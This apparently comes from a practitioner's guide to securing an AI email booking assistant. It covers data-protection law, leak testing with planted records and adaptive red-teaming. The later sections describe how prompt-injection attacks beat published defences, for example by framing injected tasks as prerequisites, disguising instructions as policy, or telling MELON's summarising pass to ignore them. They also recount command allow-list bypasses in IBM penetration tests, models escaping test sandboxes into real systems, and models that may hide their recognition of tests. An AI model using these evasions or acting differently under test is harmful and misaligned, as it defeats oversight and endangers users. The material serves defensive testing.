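A larger organisation needs a platform for work that nobody can keep up by hand, such as enforcing one registry on every employee's agent, checking signatures and hashes each time a tool loads, running each new version in a sandbox, and withdrawing a bad component everywhere at once. A small team without one can manage by using fewer add-ons and changing them less often.

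### Treating a new model as a new component

A new model can change an agent's behaviour even if every tool, description and permission stays the same. Ye and colleagues, for example, found that one model obeyed a plain fake command far more often than the others. An upgrade may improve resistance to one kind of attack while changing how the model chooses tools or interprets an ambiguous request, so approval of the old model does not cover the new one. The agencies recommend evaluating how an agent behaves when its tools and models change, and keeping a way to return to a version that worked.

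The booking developer cannot take a hash of Claude, because the model runs on Anthropic's servers. Where a fixed version is available, the developer can request it instead of a name that always points to the latest release, and record that version in the inventory. Before switching to a new model, the developer can run it on the test mailbox and compare its tool calls with the old model's. Any scanner that uses a language model needs the same care, since Koc and colleagues warn that a different model could change which skills the scanner treats as suspicious.

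## Verifying data protection

With an inventory of approved parts, the developer can trace where customers' details go, then check whether the assistant may legally process them and whether it keeps them where they belong. The developer answers the legal question through design choices and documents, but needs a test to find out whether the details stay where they should. Both checks are necessary because an assistant can pass one and fail the other. For example, it might be allowed to read Ana's booking but paste it into a reply to Ben, or it might keep a file of customers' preferences secure when the platform had no good reason to collect them.

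### What the law requires and which texts bind

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the use of personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. The UK has its own version. Both require organisations to carry out a written data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before processing that is likely to put people at high risk. In the DPIA, the organisation describes the processing and its purposes, assesses whether it is necessary and proportionate, assesses the risks to the people concerned and sets out measures to address those risks. If a high risk remains, the organisation must consult the regulator before the processing starts.

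*Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), by Spain's data protection regulator, the AEPD, includes long lists of practical measures. It treats an agent as a means of processing data, never as a purpose in itself. The assessment therefore has to cover the whole task, such as answering customers, including the work people do as well as the software.

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published a more exploratory report in January. In it, the ICO raises concerns about organisations defining purposes too broadly to suit open-ended tasks and connecting agents to databases they don't need. The ICO expressly says the report is not "guidance", according to Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection*. Turkey's guideline of March 2026 addresses similar issues under Turkish data protection law, according to Mondaq's *Personal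 Data Protection Authority has published the Agentic AI Guideline*. The Dutch regulator issued a warning about agents in February.

None of these texts is binding law. They mainly help a team predict how a regulator would apply the GDPR and its national counterparts, which are binding. The UK may soon go further with a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which UK courts would have to take into account where relevant. The ICO asked agent developers for evidence by 20 November, and *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the answers will feed into the code. In mid-November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on the subject as forthcoming.

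### The DPIA for the booking assistant

According to the AEPD, whether an agent needs a DPIA depends on the task and the type of agent. An organisation that already has a DPIA for the task should review it when an agent takes over. European guidelines from 2017 list nine warning signs and suggest that a DPIA is usually required when at least two are present. The booking assistant shows one because it uses new technology, and arguably a second because customers sometimes mention their health in emails. The developer should therefore write a DPIA, though it need not be long.

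Verification starts with the agent's purpose, because everything else depends on it. The purpose should be narrow enough to test a design against, such as "answering customers' questions about their own bookings and making the changes they ask for". A purpose like "helping to run the business" is too broad because it would justify almost any access.

Each use of the data needs a legal basis. The platform's contract with the customer covers moving a booking. In the AEPD's view, an agent that replaces a clerk and consults the same systems in the same way needs no new basis, but any additional processing does. Security logs can rest on the platform's legitimate interests if the logs are necessary and proportionate. A permanent memory of customers' preferences would need its own justification.

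The GDPR forbids organisations to process health details, which are special category data, unless a listed exception applies. A customer who asks for a ground-floor room after an operation has volunteered such details, so the developer can't avoid them by leaving a field off the booking form. Emails also contain data about people who have never dealt with the platform, such as Ana's travelling companions. On 4 December, Ireland's Data Protection Commission raised both problems in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) and observed that people who write to someone with a connected agent are unlikely to know the agent exists.

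### Controllers and processors

A controller decides why and how to process personal data, and a processor handles it on the controller's behalf. The platform is the controller for customer support, even when an agent does the work. Stan (2026), in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, quotes the ICO's Richard Nevinson as saying that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance."

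For outside services, the AEPD recommends asking what role each would have if a person did the same work, and then adding any processing that the agent itself introduces. Applied to the booking assistant, this gives roughly the following:

| Outside party | What it receives | Likely role | What the developer should settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Every prompt, including customers' details | Processor | Contract, location, storage period and any use for Anthropic's own purposes |
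| Email host | All support mail | Processor | The same points, and how long backups last |
| Telegram | The developer's instructions and the assistant's reports | Unclear if the reports name customers | Keep customers' details out of the chat |
| Payment company | Refund requests | Often a controller in its own right | Which side is responsible for what |
| Author of the email plugin | Nothing, if the plugin runs only on the workstation | None | Whether the plugin contacts its author |
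| A site with train times | A query with no personal data | None, if the site cannot link the query to a person | Whether the query contains a name or account |

Small design changes can alter the roles. By the AEPD's reasoning, a translation service that receives no personal data has no data protection role, but it becomes a processor if it links requests to a user to remember their context. A provider that uses customers' details for its own purposes, such as training a model, is more than a processor for that use.

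The privacy notice for customers has to list new recipients and storage periods. If data leaves the EU, the GDPR's rules on international transfers also apply. If the necessary safeguards are missing, the AEPD tells controllers to consider redesigning the agent or choosing another.

### Minimisation and automated decisions

Data minimisation means processing only the data that the purpose requires. The AEPD gives the example of an agent that needs to know whether an employee is on the guest list for an event. It could ask the organiser about that one person instead of downloading the whole list. The function that moves a single booking already follows this principle. In August, Hong Kong's regulator, the PCPD, similarly recommended that organisations ring-fence the information and systems that an agent may access for each purpose (*Privacy Commissioner’s Office (1) Follows up on Three Cases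 Involving Misuse*, 2026).

The AEPD also applies the principle to individual steps. A step that checks the grammar of a reply does not need the recipient's name, and the step that sends the reply does not need to analyse its content. In the assistant, the model that reads a request for a new date shouldn't receive the customer's billing address.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Moving a booking at the customer's request is unlikely to have such effects. Barring a customer from the platform could, since the AEPD counts exclusion among the most serious effects. The simplest solution is to leave such decisions to a person. That person needs the relevant facts, enough time and the authority to overrule the assistant, so routinely clicking "approve" would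 not be enough.

UK law on automated decisions is looser than EU law. Howes Percival's *ICO sounds note of caution on agentic AI* explains that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed some restrictions. A platform with customers in both the UK and the EU can avoid running two systems by following the stricter EU rule.

### Memory, logs and people's rights

The AEPD distinguishes an agent's working memory, which it uses for its tasks, from the logs of what it did. Both can hold personal data. In the worst arrangement, everything goes into one store and the agent chooses what to use. The AEPD suggests dividing memory by task, case and user, as far as the risk requires. It also recommends setting a storage period for each category of data and switching off permanent memory for risky steps. The booking developer has already ruled out permanent notes from sessions that read email, which leaves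 the conversation history, the logs and the mailbox.

The AEPD recommends keeping the inputs, intermediate data and settings that a developer needs to explain or repeat a decision. This conflicts with its advice that logs contain no more than is essential. To resolve part of the conflict, it recommends that shared components, such as the model, record only the origin and type of each request. Any content should go in a separate log for each task, under the controller's own rules.

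Tamper-evident logs make the conflict worse because they reveal any later alteration, so removing one customer's details looks like tampering. The developer can avoid this by identifying the customer in the log only by a random reference number and keeping the details in a separate file, which they can delete without changing the log. Tamper-evident logs are among the subjects of the ICO's 30 questions to developers, according to Rijo (2026) in *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*.

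Customers have the right to access, correct and erase their data in all these stores and to object to its use, and the platform normally has one month to respond. If the assistant wrote a note about Ana in March, the developer must be able to find it when she asks for her data in June. The AEPD expects the design to make this possible from the start. Erasure has exceptions, such as invoices that tax law requires the platform to keep, and the DPIA should list them so that staff don't have to work them out when a request arrives.

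### Finding privacy threats with LINDDUN

LINDDUN is a method for privacy threat modelling, developed at the Belgian university KU Leuven. Like STRIDE, it works through the data flow diagram. Its name comes from seven kinds of threat:

- linking: someone connects two bookings under different names to the same person
- identifying: a supposedly anonymous complaint reveals who wrote it
- non-repudiation: a customer cannot deny having sent a message that the platform kept for no good reason
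- detecting: a reply reveals that someone is a customer, even though it discloses nothing else
- data disclosure: the assistant collects, keeps or shares more than it should
- unawareness and unintervenability: customers don't know about the agent or cannot influence what happens to their data
- non-compliance: the platform breaks the law or its own policy

The third item shows how privacy and security can conflict. Under STRIDE, being unable to prove who ordered a refund is a threat, while under LINDDUN, having too much proof is one. The developer needs proof of who ordered a refund, but not of who made a casual enquiry.

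The AEPD recommends its own method, LIINE4DU, which has ten categories. It drops non-compliance and adds inaccuracy, exclusion, deception and data breaches. Inaccuracy is a useful addition for an agent, because a language model can invent a detail about a customer and save it as a fact. Either method gives the developer a list of specific failures to test for. For example, the "detecting" threat, which could easily be missed in a security model, leads to a test in which a stranger asks whether Ben has a booking.

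### Testing with planted records

The AEPD distinguishes verification from validation. Verification uses reviews and code analysis to check that a system matches its design, while validation involves running the system to check that it meets real needs. Verification takes less effort and should come first. The developer compares each data flow on the map with the recipients in the DPIA. They then open a session for Ana and call the booking function directly with Ben's booking number. Ordinary code gives the same result for the same input, so the developer can learn more about this control from a few dozen such calls than from hundreds of conversations with the model.

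Validation needs planted records, which are fake records with marked values that should never turn up in the wrong place:

1. Build a full copy of the system, with a test mailbox and database and no real customers.
2. Invent some customers and give each a different marker in each store. If Ana has one phone number in the database and another in an old email, the developer can tell which store a leaked number came from.
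3. Add some unusual facts, such as Ben's request for a room away from the parrots. A model may translate or rephrase a fact, and a search for exact text would then miss it.
4. Write down where each marker may appear. Ana's number may appear in a database call during her own session, for example, but never in Ben's.
5. Run ordinary tasks, including some that make it tempting to share too much. A customer might ask who else is staying that weekend, or a husband might ask about his wife's booking.
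6. Run hostile tasks, such as an email that tells the assistant to include other customers' details in its reply.
7. Record what happens from outside the agent and search everything for the markers, including common encodings of them. A person should also read a sample for rephrased facts.
8. Place a marker in each location on purpose and check that the search finds it. Without this step, a clean result may only mean that the search is broken.

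A clean reply does not show that the run was clean, so the search has to cover much more than the assistant's answers:

| Where to search | Example of a leak |
|---|---|
| Replies | Ben's phone number in an email to Ana |
| Tool arguments | Ana's full history in a calendar query that needs only a date |
| Prompts to the model provider | A billing address in a request about dates |
| Network requests | A marker in the web address of an image or link preview |
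| Logs | Message content in a log that should hold only reference numbers |
| Memory and summaries | A saved note from a session that should leave none |
| Other users' sessions | A marker from Ana's session in the prompt for Ben's |

Benchmarks suggest that testing should give ordinary tasks as much attention as attacks. *PrivacyLens* (2024) gave language models access to private information and asked them to write a message for a user, with no attacker involved. GPT-4 leaked sensitive information in 26% of cases and Llama 3 70B in 39%, even when told to protect privacy. The models did better when researchers asked them whether sharing the information would be appropriate. Asking an assistant about privacy is therefore a poor substitute for observing how it handles private information during a task.

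*MAGPIE* (2025) tested agents on 200 tasks that required them to cooperate while keeping some information private. Gemini 2.5 Pro revealed up to 51% of the sensitive information and GPT-5 up to 35%, although both had explicit instructions not to. Newer models have since replaced all four models, and may do better. The scores also depend on the benchmarks' own scenarios and judgements about what is appropriate to share, so they don't measure the booking assistant's leak rate.

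### Testing deletion

To test deletion, the developer invents another customer, Cara, and runs several sessions with her, long enough for the harness to summarise the history. They carry out an erasure request, then search the database, mailbox, conversation files, summaries, retrieval index and logs for her markers. The only matches should be those the DPIA allows, such as an invoice. Ana's records should still be intact, since a careless deletion can remove too much.

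Summaries need particular care because they may identify a customer without containing her name or number. For example, the assistant may have reduced Cara's emails to "the guest with the parrot complaint always asks for refunds". The developer can find such notes more easily if each one records the customer and session it came from.

The developer should search the files first, and only then open a new session and ask about Cara. If the assistant answers that it knows nothing, the record may still exist but not have been included in the prompt. For the same reason, telling an agent to forget something does not amount to deleting it. The AEPD distinguishes switching off memory from prompting the agent to disregard what it has stored.

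The developer can also move the test system's clock past the end of each storage period and confirm that the system deletes the data automatically. They can restore an old backup too, which will bring back Cara's data unless the system keeps a list of erasures and reapplies it. Data on Anthropic's or the email host's servers is harder to check. The developer can request deletion and inspect whatever the service makes visible, but has to rely on the provider's word or an independent audit for the rest.

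### What 300 clean runs establish

Suppose the developer completes 300 runs and finds no leak. If every run has the same chance *p* of a leak, independently of the others, then the chance of finding none in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the leak rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

For 300 runs, the bound is 0.99%. At a leak rate of 1%, a platform that receives 50 support emails a day could still expect about 180 leaks in the first year and about 1,000 over 100,000 runs, which would take five and a half years.

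This is an upper bound. The true rate may be far lower, but the test cannot show whether it is. An assistant that leaks once in a thousand runs would pass a 300-run test 74% of the time. To reduce the bound to one leak per 10,000 runs, the developer would need about 30,000 clean runs.

The calculation also depends on conditions that are easy to break. If the 300 runs consist of 30 emails repeated ten times each, and repeats of the same email tend to give the same result, the test has closer to 30 independent runs and the bound rises to almost 10%. If the search finds only 80% of leaks, the bound for 300 independent runs rises from 1% to about 1.2%. When a run leaks and the developer changes the system, the count has to start again because the earlier runs tested a different system. If only 100 of the 300 runs used hostile emails, the bound for hostile emails is about 3%, and it covers only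 attacks like the ones in the test.

A small developer will never run enough tests to rule out rare leaks, but limiting each session to one customer's bookings makes any leak less harmful. The developer tests the booking function directly to check that limit, then uses the 300 runs to look for leaks that the limit doesn't prevent, such as Ana's details appearing in a log.

### Contracts, promises and other weak evidence

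A contract with a processor does not prove that data stays where it should, though teams often treat it as proof. The contract is legally required and gives the platform a remedy if the processor breaks it, but it does not stop an email from going to the wrong customer. The AEPD warns that online services change their terms unilaterally and sometimes alter the service itself without notice. Where the effects on people could be serious, it wants controllers to collect evidence beyond the formal requirements, such as their own tests and reports of incidents at other organisations.

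A promise not to train on customers' data covers even less. The Data Protection Commission reports that several companies had planned to train models on private messages obtained through agents, and dropped the plans after the Commission intervened. Such a promise matters because removing one person's data from a trained model is very difficult. But a provider can keep it and still store every prompt for months, and the assistant can still send one customer's booking to another.

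The AEPD accepts the Rule of Two as a minimum threshold but notes that it concerns only cybersecurity, so an agent can satisfy it while using out-of-date records or collecting more data than it needs. A finished DPIA can also be misleading if nobody has compared it with the running system. The developer should attach the results of the planted-record and deletion tests to the DPIA, along with the versions of the model, plugin and settings used, and repeat the tests when any of these changes.

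## Testing the agent against attackers

The hostile emails in the planted-record test all had fixed wording, but a real attacker rewrites an email that fails. A team can attack its own agent in three ways to learn how well it would resist such an attacker, and the results mean different things.

A benchmark runs a fixed set of attacks. AgentDojo, released in 2024, gives an agent ordinary tasks with tools such as email and hides an attacker's instructions in the material it reads. It measures the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal under stated test conditions. In adaptive red teaming, people or programs play the attacker, study each failure and change the attack to get around the defence. In a penetration test, the testers attack the whole application, including its code, accounts and hosting, and may find flaws unrelated to the model.

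| Test | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark of fixed attacks | Whether a new version resists known attacks better than the last one | Whether it resists an attack written specially for it |
| Adaptive red teaming | Whether an attacker with a given budget can beat the defence | That no attacker could beat it |
| Penetration test | Which weaknesses an attacker can combine, and how far they lead | How often an attack would work, or what the testers had no time to examine |

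### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

The best evidence for adaptive testing is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), the study whose results Willison reported. It covers 12 published defences of four types. Most of the defences target prompt injection, but RPO and Circuit Breakers mainly target jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make a model break its developer's rules.

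| Type of defence | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching: above 95%; RPO: 98% |
| Training the model on examples of attacks | StruQ: every case tested; MetaSecAlign: 96%; Circuit Breakers: 100% |
| A separate filter that looks for attacks | Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard and Model Armor: above 90%; PIGuard: 71% |
| A hidden check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about | Data Sentinel: every case tested; MELON: 95% |

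Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues also saw rates as low as 1% when they ran AgentDojo's fixed attacks against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported 2% on the same benchmark. The higher rates came from different attacks on the same defences.

The automated attacks ran in a loop in which a program proposed attack texts, tried them on the defended model, scored the results and used the best texts to write the next batch. In the search version, a language model suggested changes to the most successful texts so far. In the reinforcement-learning version, the attacking model also learned from each round. More than 500 people attacked the defences by hand in an online competition.

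The successful attacks exploited the way each defence worked. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model on task. The attackers got round this by presenting their own task as a step the agent had to complete before the user's. Filters flag text that resembles an attack, so the attackers disguised their instructions as a routine company policy.

The MELON defence runs the model a second time with a harmless request to summarise the same material, and raises an alarm if the model makes the same tool calls again. The search attack succeeded against it 76% of the time when the attacking program had no information about how MELON works. With that information, the program added a line telling any model that was only summarising to ignore the attack's instructions. The second run then no longer repeated the tool calls, and the success rate rose to 95%.

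These rates are close to a worst case. The attackers had plenty of computing power, and those facing a filter could also see how confident it was, which a customer of the booking platform could not. The researchers used different benchmarks for different defences, so the table can't be used to rank them. They still think filters are worth having against unsophisticated attacks. None of the 12 defences limits what a hijacked agent can do, so the results are not evidence against designs that do, such as a separate planner and reader.

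On a subset of the tests, the human competitors collectively beat every defence, while the automated search attack succeeded 69% of the time. This compares several hundred people with one program, so it does not show that a single tester would do better than the program, but it does suggest that a small team should use both.

### Why the number of attempts matters

A low success rate per attempt offers little protection against an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

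1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

At a rate of 1%, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success.

| Success rate per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

A customer can send the booking assistant 100 emails at almost no cost. A limit on emails per sender would help, but an attacker could use several addresses, or send one email to 100 businesses with similar agents and wait for one of the agents to fail.

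In practice, attempts are rarely independent. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's February 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.6 controlling a computer through its screen. Without safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Independent attempts would have reached 78.6% after about eight tries. This is probably because some scenarios gave way quickly while others resisted nearly every attack. An attacker who learns from failures has the opposite effect, because later attempts become more likely to succeed.

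### How well current models resist injection

A system card is a developer's published report on its tests of a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, gives unusually detailed injection results. The coding and screen-control tests used Shade, an adaptive attack program from the testing firm Gray Swan. The browser test used attacks that testers had developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7.

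The main safeguards are probes, which inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. The browser test used auto mode, whose action classifier works alongside the probes. Each cell gives the share of attempts that succeeded, then the number of scenarios in which at least one did.

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Model | Safeguards off | Safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier Shade | 200 | Fable 5.1 | 9.26%; 31 of 40 | 2.05%; 18 of 40 |
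| | | Opus 5 | 2.68%; 27 of 40 | 0.39%; 11 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger Shade | 200 | Fable 5.1 | 56.87%; 38 of 40 | 12.80%; 36 of 40 |
| | | Opus 5 | 90.93%; 40 of 40 | 18.21%; 40 of 40 |
| Screen control | 200 | Fable 5.1 | 0.07%; 2 of 14 | 0.07%; 2 of 14 |
| | | Opus 5 | 0.18%; 1 of 14 | 0.18%; 1 of 14 |
| Browser | 10 | Fable 5.1 | 2.64%; 10 of 110 | 0%; 0 of 110 |
| | | Opus 5 | 2.09%; 7 of 110 | 0%; 0 of 110 |

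The success rate of Shade's attacks on Opus 5 without safeguards rose from 2.68% to 90.93% in the same coding scenarios when Gray Swan trained Shade for longer and on more varied attacks. A team that saw only the first figure would have badly overestimated the model's resistance. Anthropic considers the stronger test far harsher than real conditions because Shade trained on the same 40 scenarios it then attacked. Real attackers usually don't know their target so well, and repeated attempts make them easier to catch.

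The two figures in each cell can also give very different impressions. With probes on, the earlier Shade succeeded in only 0.39% of its attempts on Opus 5, but it broke 11 of the 40 scenarios at least once. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, Shade would have broken about 22 scenarios, so the successes were concentrated in the weaker ones. The booking developer needs to know which scenarios those are, because an attacker has to break only one of them to do harm.

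When a safety classifier suspects that a request to Fable 5.1 involves hacking, it passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the earlier coding test, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests that received a valid response, so the 9.26% result for Fable 5.1 mostly measures Opus 4.8. No attack succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, although the classifier may have left it the milder attacks.

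The same arrangement probably explains why two figures for the previous model, Fable 5, differ so much. Digital Applied (2026) reports a coding success rate of 0.41% from Anthropic's June system card, with 200 attempts per scenario. In September, when Anthropic first included the fallback model in this test, the rate was 9.70%. Fable 5.2 replaced Fable 5.1 in November and still uses Opus 4.8 as its fallback for cybersecurity requests. But *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks in early testing. Fable 5.2 now answers more of these requests itself, so the September figures may not apply to it.

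Gray Swan compared different companies' models using 1,804 attacks from its public competitions, across 37 scenarios. The probability that an attacker succeeded within 15 attempts was 1.0% against Fable 5.1, 4.8% against Opus 5 and 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash. For most other models, it was between 24% and 53%. Anthropic's models ran without their injection-specific safeguards, while the others ran as their developers offer them to the public, with or without extra protection. Gray Swan chose attacks that had worked on many models and did not adapt them during the test.

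The tasks in that benchmark most like the booking assistant's are the ones where the model calls tools. On those tasks, the attack success rate against Fable 5.1 was 0.0% after 15 attempts. The system card's adaptive tests don't cover an assistant that answers email, so the developer has no published figure to rely on for that case.

A newer model can also resist injection better in one setting and worse in another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test, but one regression. According to Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026), the new model resists hostile web pages and tool results better but is more vulnerable to text that users paste in themselves. If the booking developer copies a customer's email into Telegram and asks for advice, the customer's text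 arrives as part of the developer's message. The tests should therefore include pasted text as well as the mailbox.

Some widely shared figures do not measure resistance to attacks. The AI Risk Quadrant, a review of 100 agents, scored each agent's attack surface, blast radius and defences, and 11% had both a large attack surface and strong defences. Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026) presents that 11% in its headline as the share of agents that survive a single hostile document. However, an agent with very few inputs would fall outside the 11% however safe it was.

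The fallback results also show that a test is hard to interpret when several things change at once. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) presents an adaptive method from a 14-model study that isolates individual variables. For the booking assistant, the developer would change only the model, or only the filter, between two runs of the same test. If both changed, a better result would not show which change had helped.

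### Two penetration tests at IBM

Tests of the model alone leave out most of the application. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) describe two tests their IBM team ran on proprietary agents in 2025. They wanted to know whether products with stricter coding standards and formal reviews had fewer weaknesses than open-source agents.

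The first agent helped developers fix bugs in projects on GitHub. When a developer tagged a bug report, the agent read the report and its comments, examined a copy of the code and proposed a fix. The testers received the application's code, a diagram of its infrastructure and a separate copy of the system to attack. They say access to the application's code sped up their work but was not necessary. They considered attacks by an outsider, who could read a project and file reports, and by an owner, who could also change the project's code.

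The outsider could lead the agent to propose a harmful fix by including a made-up error message in a report. The agent compared the error messages in a report with the code, and when they disagreed, it often relied on the report. It also gave detailed feedback on failed attacks, which an attacker could use to practise on their own project before moving to someone else's.

The outsider could also take control of the machine the agent ran on. The agent could use only approved commands, but some of these had little-known features that start other programs. The testers used these features to run their own commands, connect the machine to a server they controlled and reach cloud storage holding copies of other projects.

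The second product was a platform on which users could build their own agents. The testers acted as an ordinary user with access to the design page. Two of the platform's tools ran Python code on the company's servers. When the testers asked for code that would give an outside machine control, the model identified it as potentially unsafe but wrote and ran it anyway. A more cautious model would not have fixed the vulnerability, because a debugging page ran users' code without involving the model. Through both tools, the testers found unrestricted outgoing connections, sensitive certificates and files left over from earlier sessions, which might have belonged to other users.

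Afterwards, Eykholt and colleagues asked the development teams what they had relied on for protection. They describe three failures:

- User approval: the first team treated the tag on a bug report as consent to anything the agent did next. But GitHub's formatting can hide text from a human reader while leaving it in the version that the agent receives. A developer could read the whole visible report carefully and still approve an attack.
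- Command allow-list: the software compared each command with fixed text patterns. Once a command matched the approved list, the software skipped the list of banned commands, so an attacker could attach a banned command to an approved one. The patterns also took no account of everything an approved command could do.
- Existing infrastructure: the team assumed that a cloud system which had hosted ordinary applications safely could also host an agent. Its monitoring did not flag the attack because the activity came from a trusted internal service, not from an outside address.

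Two tests by one team cannot show how common these flaws are, and the products may have improved since. But a model benchmark would have missed most of them. Eykholt and colleagues also reviewed OpenClaw's code as of February 2026 and found that its allow-lists apply at several levels, with complicated rules about which takes priority. A user can easily write a policy that doesn't do what they intended, so the booking developer should test the assistant with its actual settings.

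### A test plan for the booking assistant

The threat model already lists the harms that matter, so the developer can turn each impact scenario into a goal for the testers:

| Impact scenario | The attacker's goal | Evidence of success |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of customer records | Get Ben's details to an address that isn't his | A planted marker arrives in an outside mailbox |
| Corruption of bookings | Change a booking that the sender doesn't own | The database differs before and after |
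| Phishing of customers | Make the assistant send Ben a link of the attacker's choice | The link appears in Ben's test mailbox |
| Poisoning of memory | Make one session's email affect a later session | A stored note, or a change in a later reply |
| Disruption of bookings | Slow the website down for everyone else | Response times on a test copy of the site |

MATRA splits each of these harms into two steps, manipulating the model and then causing the damage, which the developer can test separately. For the first step, the testers write emails to try to make the reader return values they have chosen. For the second, they assume that the manipulation has succeeded and send any values or tool calls they like directly to the harness, bypassing the model.

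The second part needs only a few attempts, as do the direct calls to the booking function in the data protection tests. If the harness blocks every attempt to access Ben's booking from Ana's session, the success rate of the first part matters much less for that harm.

Before the tests begin, the developer should write down how many attempts the attacker gets, how much time they have, and what they know and can see. The malicious customer in the threat model, for example, has an email account and can read the assistant's replies. The testers should also know how the defences work, as Nasr and colleagues recommend, since a real attacker may find out. A solo developer might reasonably allow 200 automated attempts per goal, the number Anthropic uses in its coding tests, plus a day's work by someone who did not build the assistant.

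The developer can reuse the test copy from the data protection tests, as long as it cannot reach real mail servers or payment accounts. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, from July 2026, describes how Claude models reached the internet during outside firms' security tests and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Nine days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Unlike those tests, the booking assistant's are not about hacking, but its test copy could still email a real customer if someone left the live mail account connected.

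For each attempt, the developer records whether the model followed the injected instruction, whether the harness let the action through and how much harm resulted. If the developer counted only successful injections, a test in which the model obeyed 50 emails but the harness blocked every resulting action would look worse than one in which a single email leaked 1,000 records. As in the planted-record tests, the evidence should come from outside the agent. Nasr and colleagues warn that models used as judges can be fooled too, and they checked all their successful attacks by hand.

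The developer has to measure usefulness alongside resistance to attack, because an assistant that does nothing would pass every attack test. The security company Reco gave Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 nearly identical safety scores, but Fable 5 returned an empty response 61% of the time, compared with 1% for Opus 4.8. The developer can mix genuine requests with the attacks and count how many the assistant completes correctly. Some emails should contain both, such as a real request for a new date followed by an injected instruction. BeSafe-Bench, a benchmark mentioned by Tech Times, combines the two measures. None of the 13 agents it tested completed even 40% of its tasks while following every safety rule.

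The developer then turns every successful attack into a regression test and runs it again after any change to the model, prompt, plugins or settings. The tests should include variations on each attack, since a fix may block only the original wording. Over time this collection becomes a benchmark of fixed attacks, with the same weakness as any other such benchmark, so a major change also calls for a new round of adaptive attacks. If attacks keep succeeding, the developer should return to the design, as Lipner and Howard advise for penetration tests.

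### When a good result is misleading

An attack success rate of zero may mean only that the attacks were too weak or the test did not work. The developer can check by running the same attacks with the defences switched off. If they still fail, the result is not evidence that the defences work. The developer should also check and log the settings of each run, and record which model answered, especially if the provider may substitute another. Gray Swan discovered that several of its earlier tests, labelled as running without the models' extended reasoning, had run with it on because the default had changed.

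A model may also have seen the test before. The security company Endor Labs tests coding agents on fixing real software flaws. Its *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass* reports that the company removed 63 solutions because the model had recalled the published fix from its training. Although these were coding tasks, a model can memorise a public set of injection attacks in the same way. It is less likely to have seen attacks that the developer writes privately for the booking assistant.

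Test recognition is harder to deal with. A model that realises it is in a test may behave more carefully than it would with real customers, so the measured success rate of attacks would be too low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that the company's models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes. For the system card, Anthropic looked for cases in which the model wrote that someone was grading it, but this method misses cases in which the model notices and doesn't write it down. Fable 5.1 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5.1, which is among the best Anthropic has tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, so a lack of such comments is only weak evidence that the model didn't notice the test.

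The booking developer can make the model less likely to recognise a test by making the test resemble normal work. A mailbox with three customers and an attack in every message is an obvious test. A better one has hundreds of invented customers, long email threads with typing errors, and attacks in only a small share of messages. The developer can run the same attacks in both mailboxes and compare the results. If far fewer attacks succeeded in the obvious test, that would suggest that the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, but equal success rates could also mean that it recognised both. The direct tests of the harness avoid this problem, because the booking function checks who owns a booking in the same way whether or not the model recognises the test.

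## Testing failure and recovery without an attacker

An assistant that resists every attack can still do serious damage while carrying out an ordinary request. It may misread the goal, for example by deleting the support inbox when the developer asks it to "clear" the backlog. It may write a plausible but wrong command, like the one in the threat model that cancelled paid bookings. Or it may meet an obstacle, such as a fully booked date, and get round it in a way nobody wanted. Attack tests are likely to miss these failures because they happen without any hostile text.

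### Three accidents

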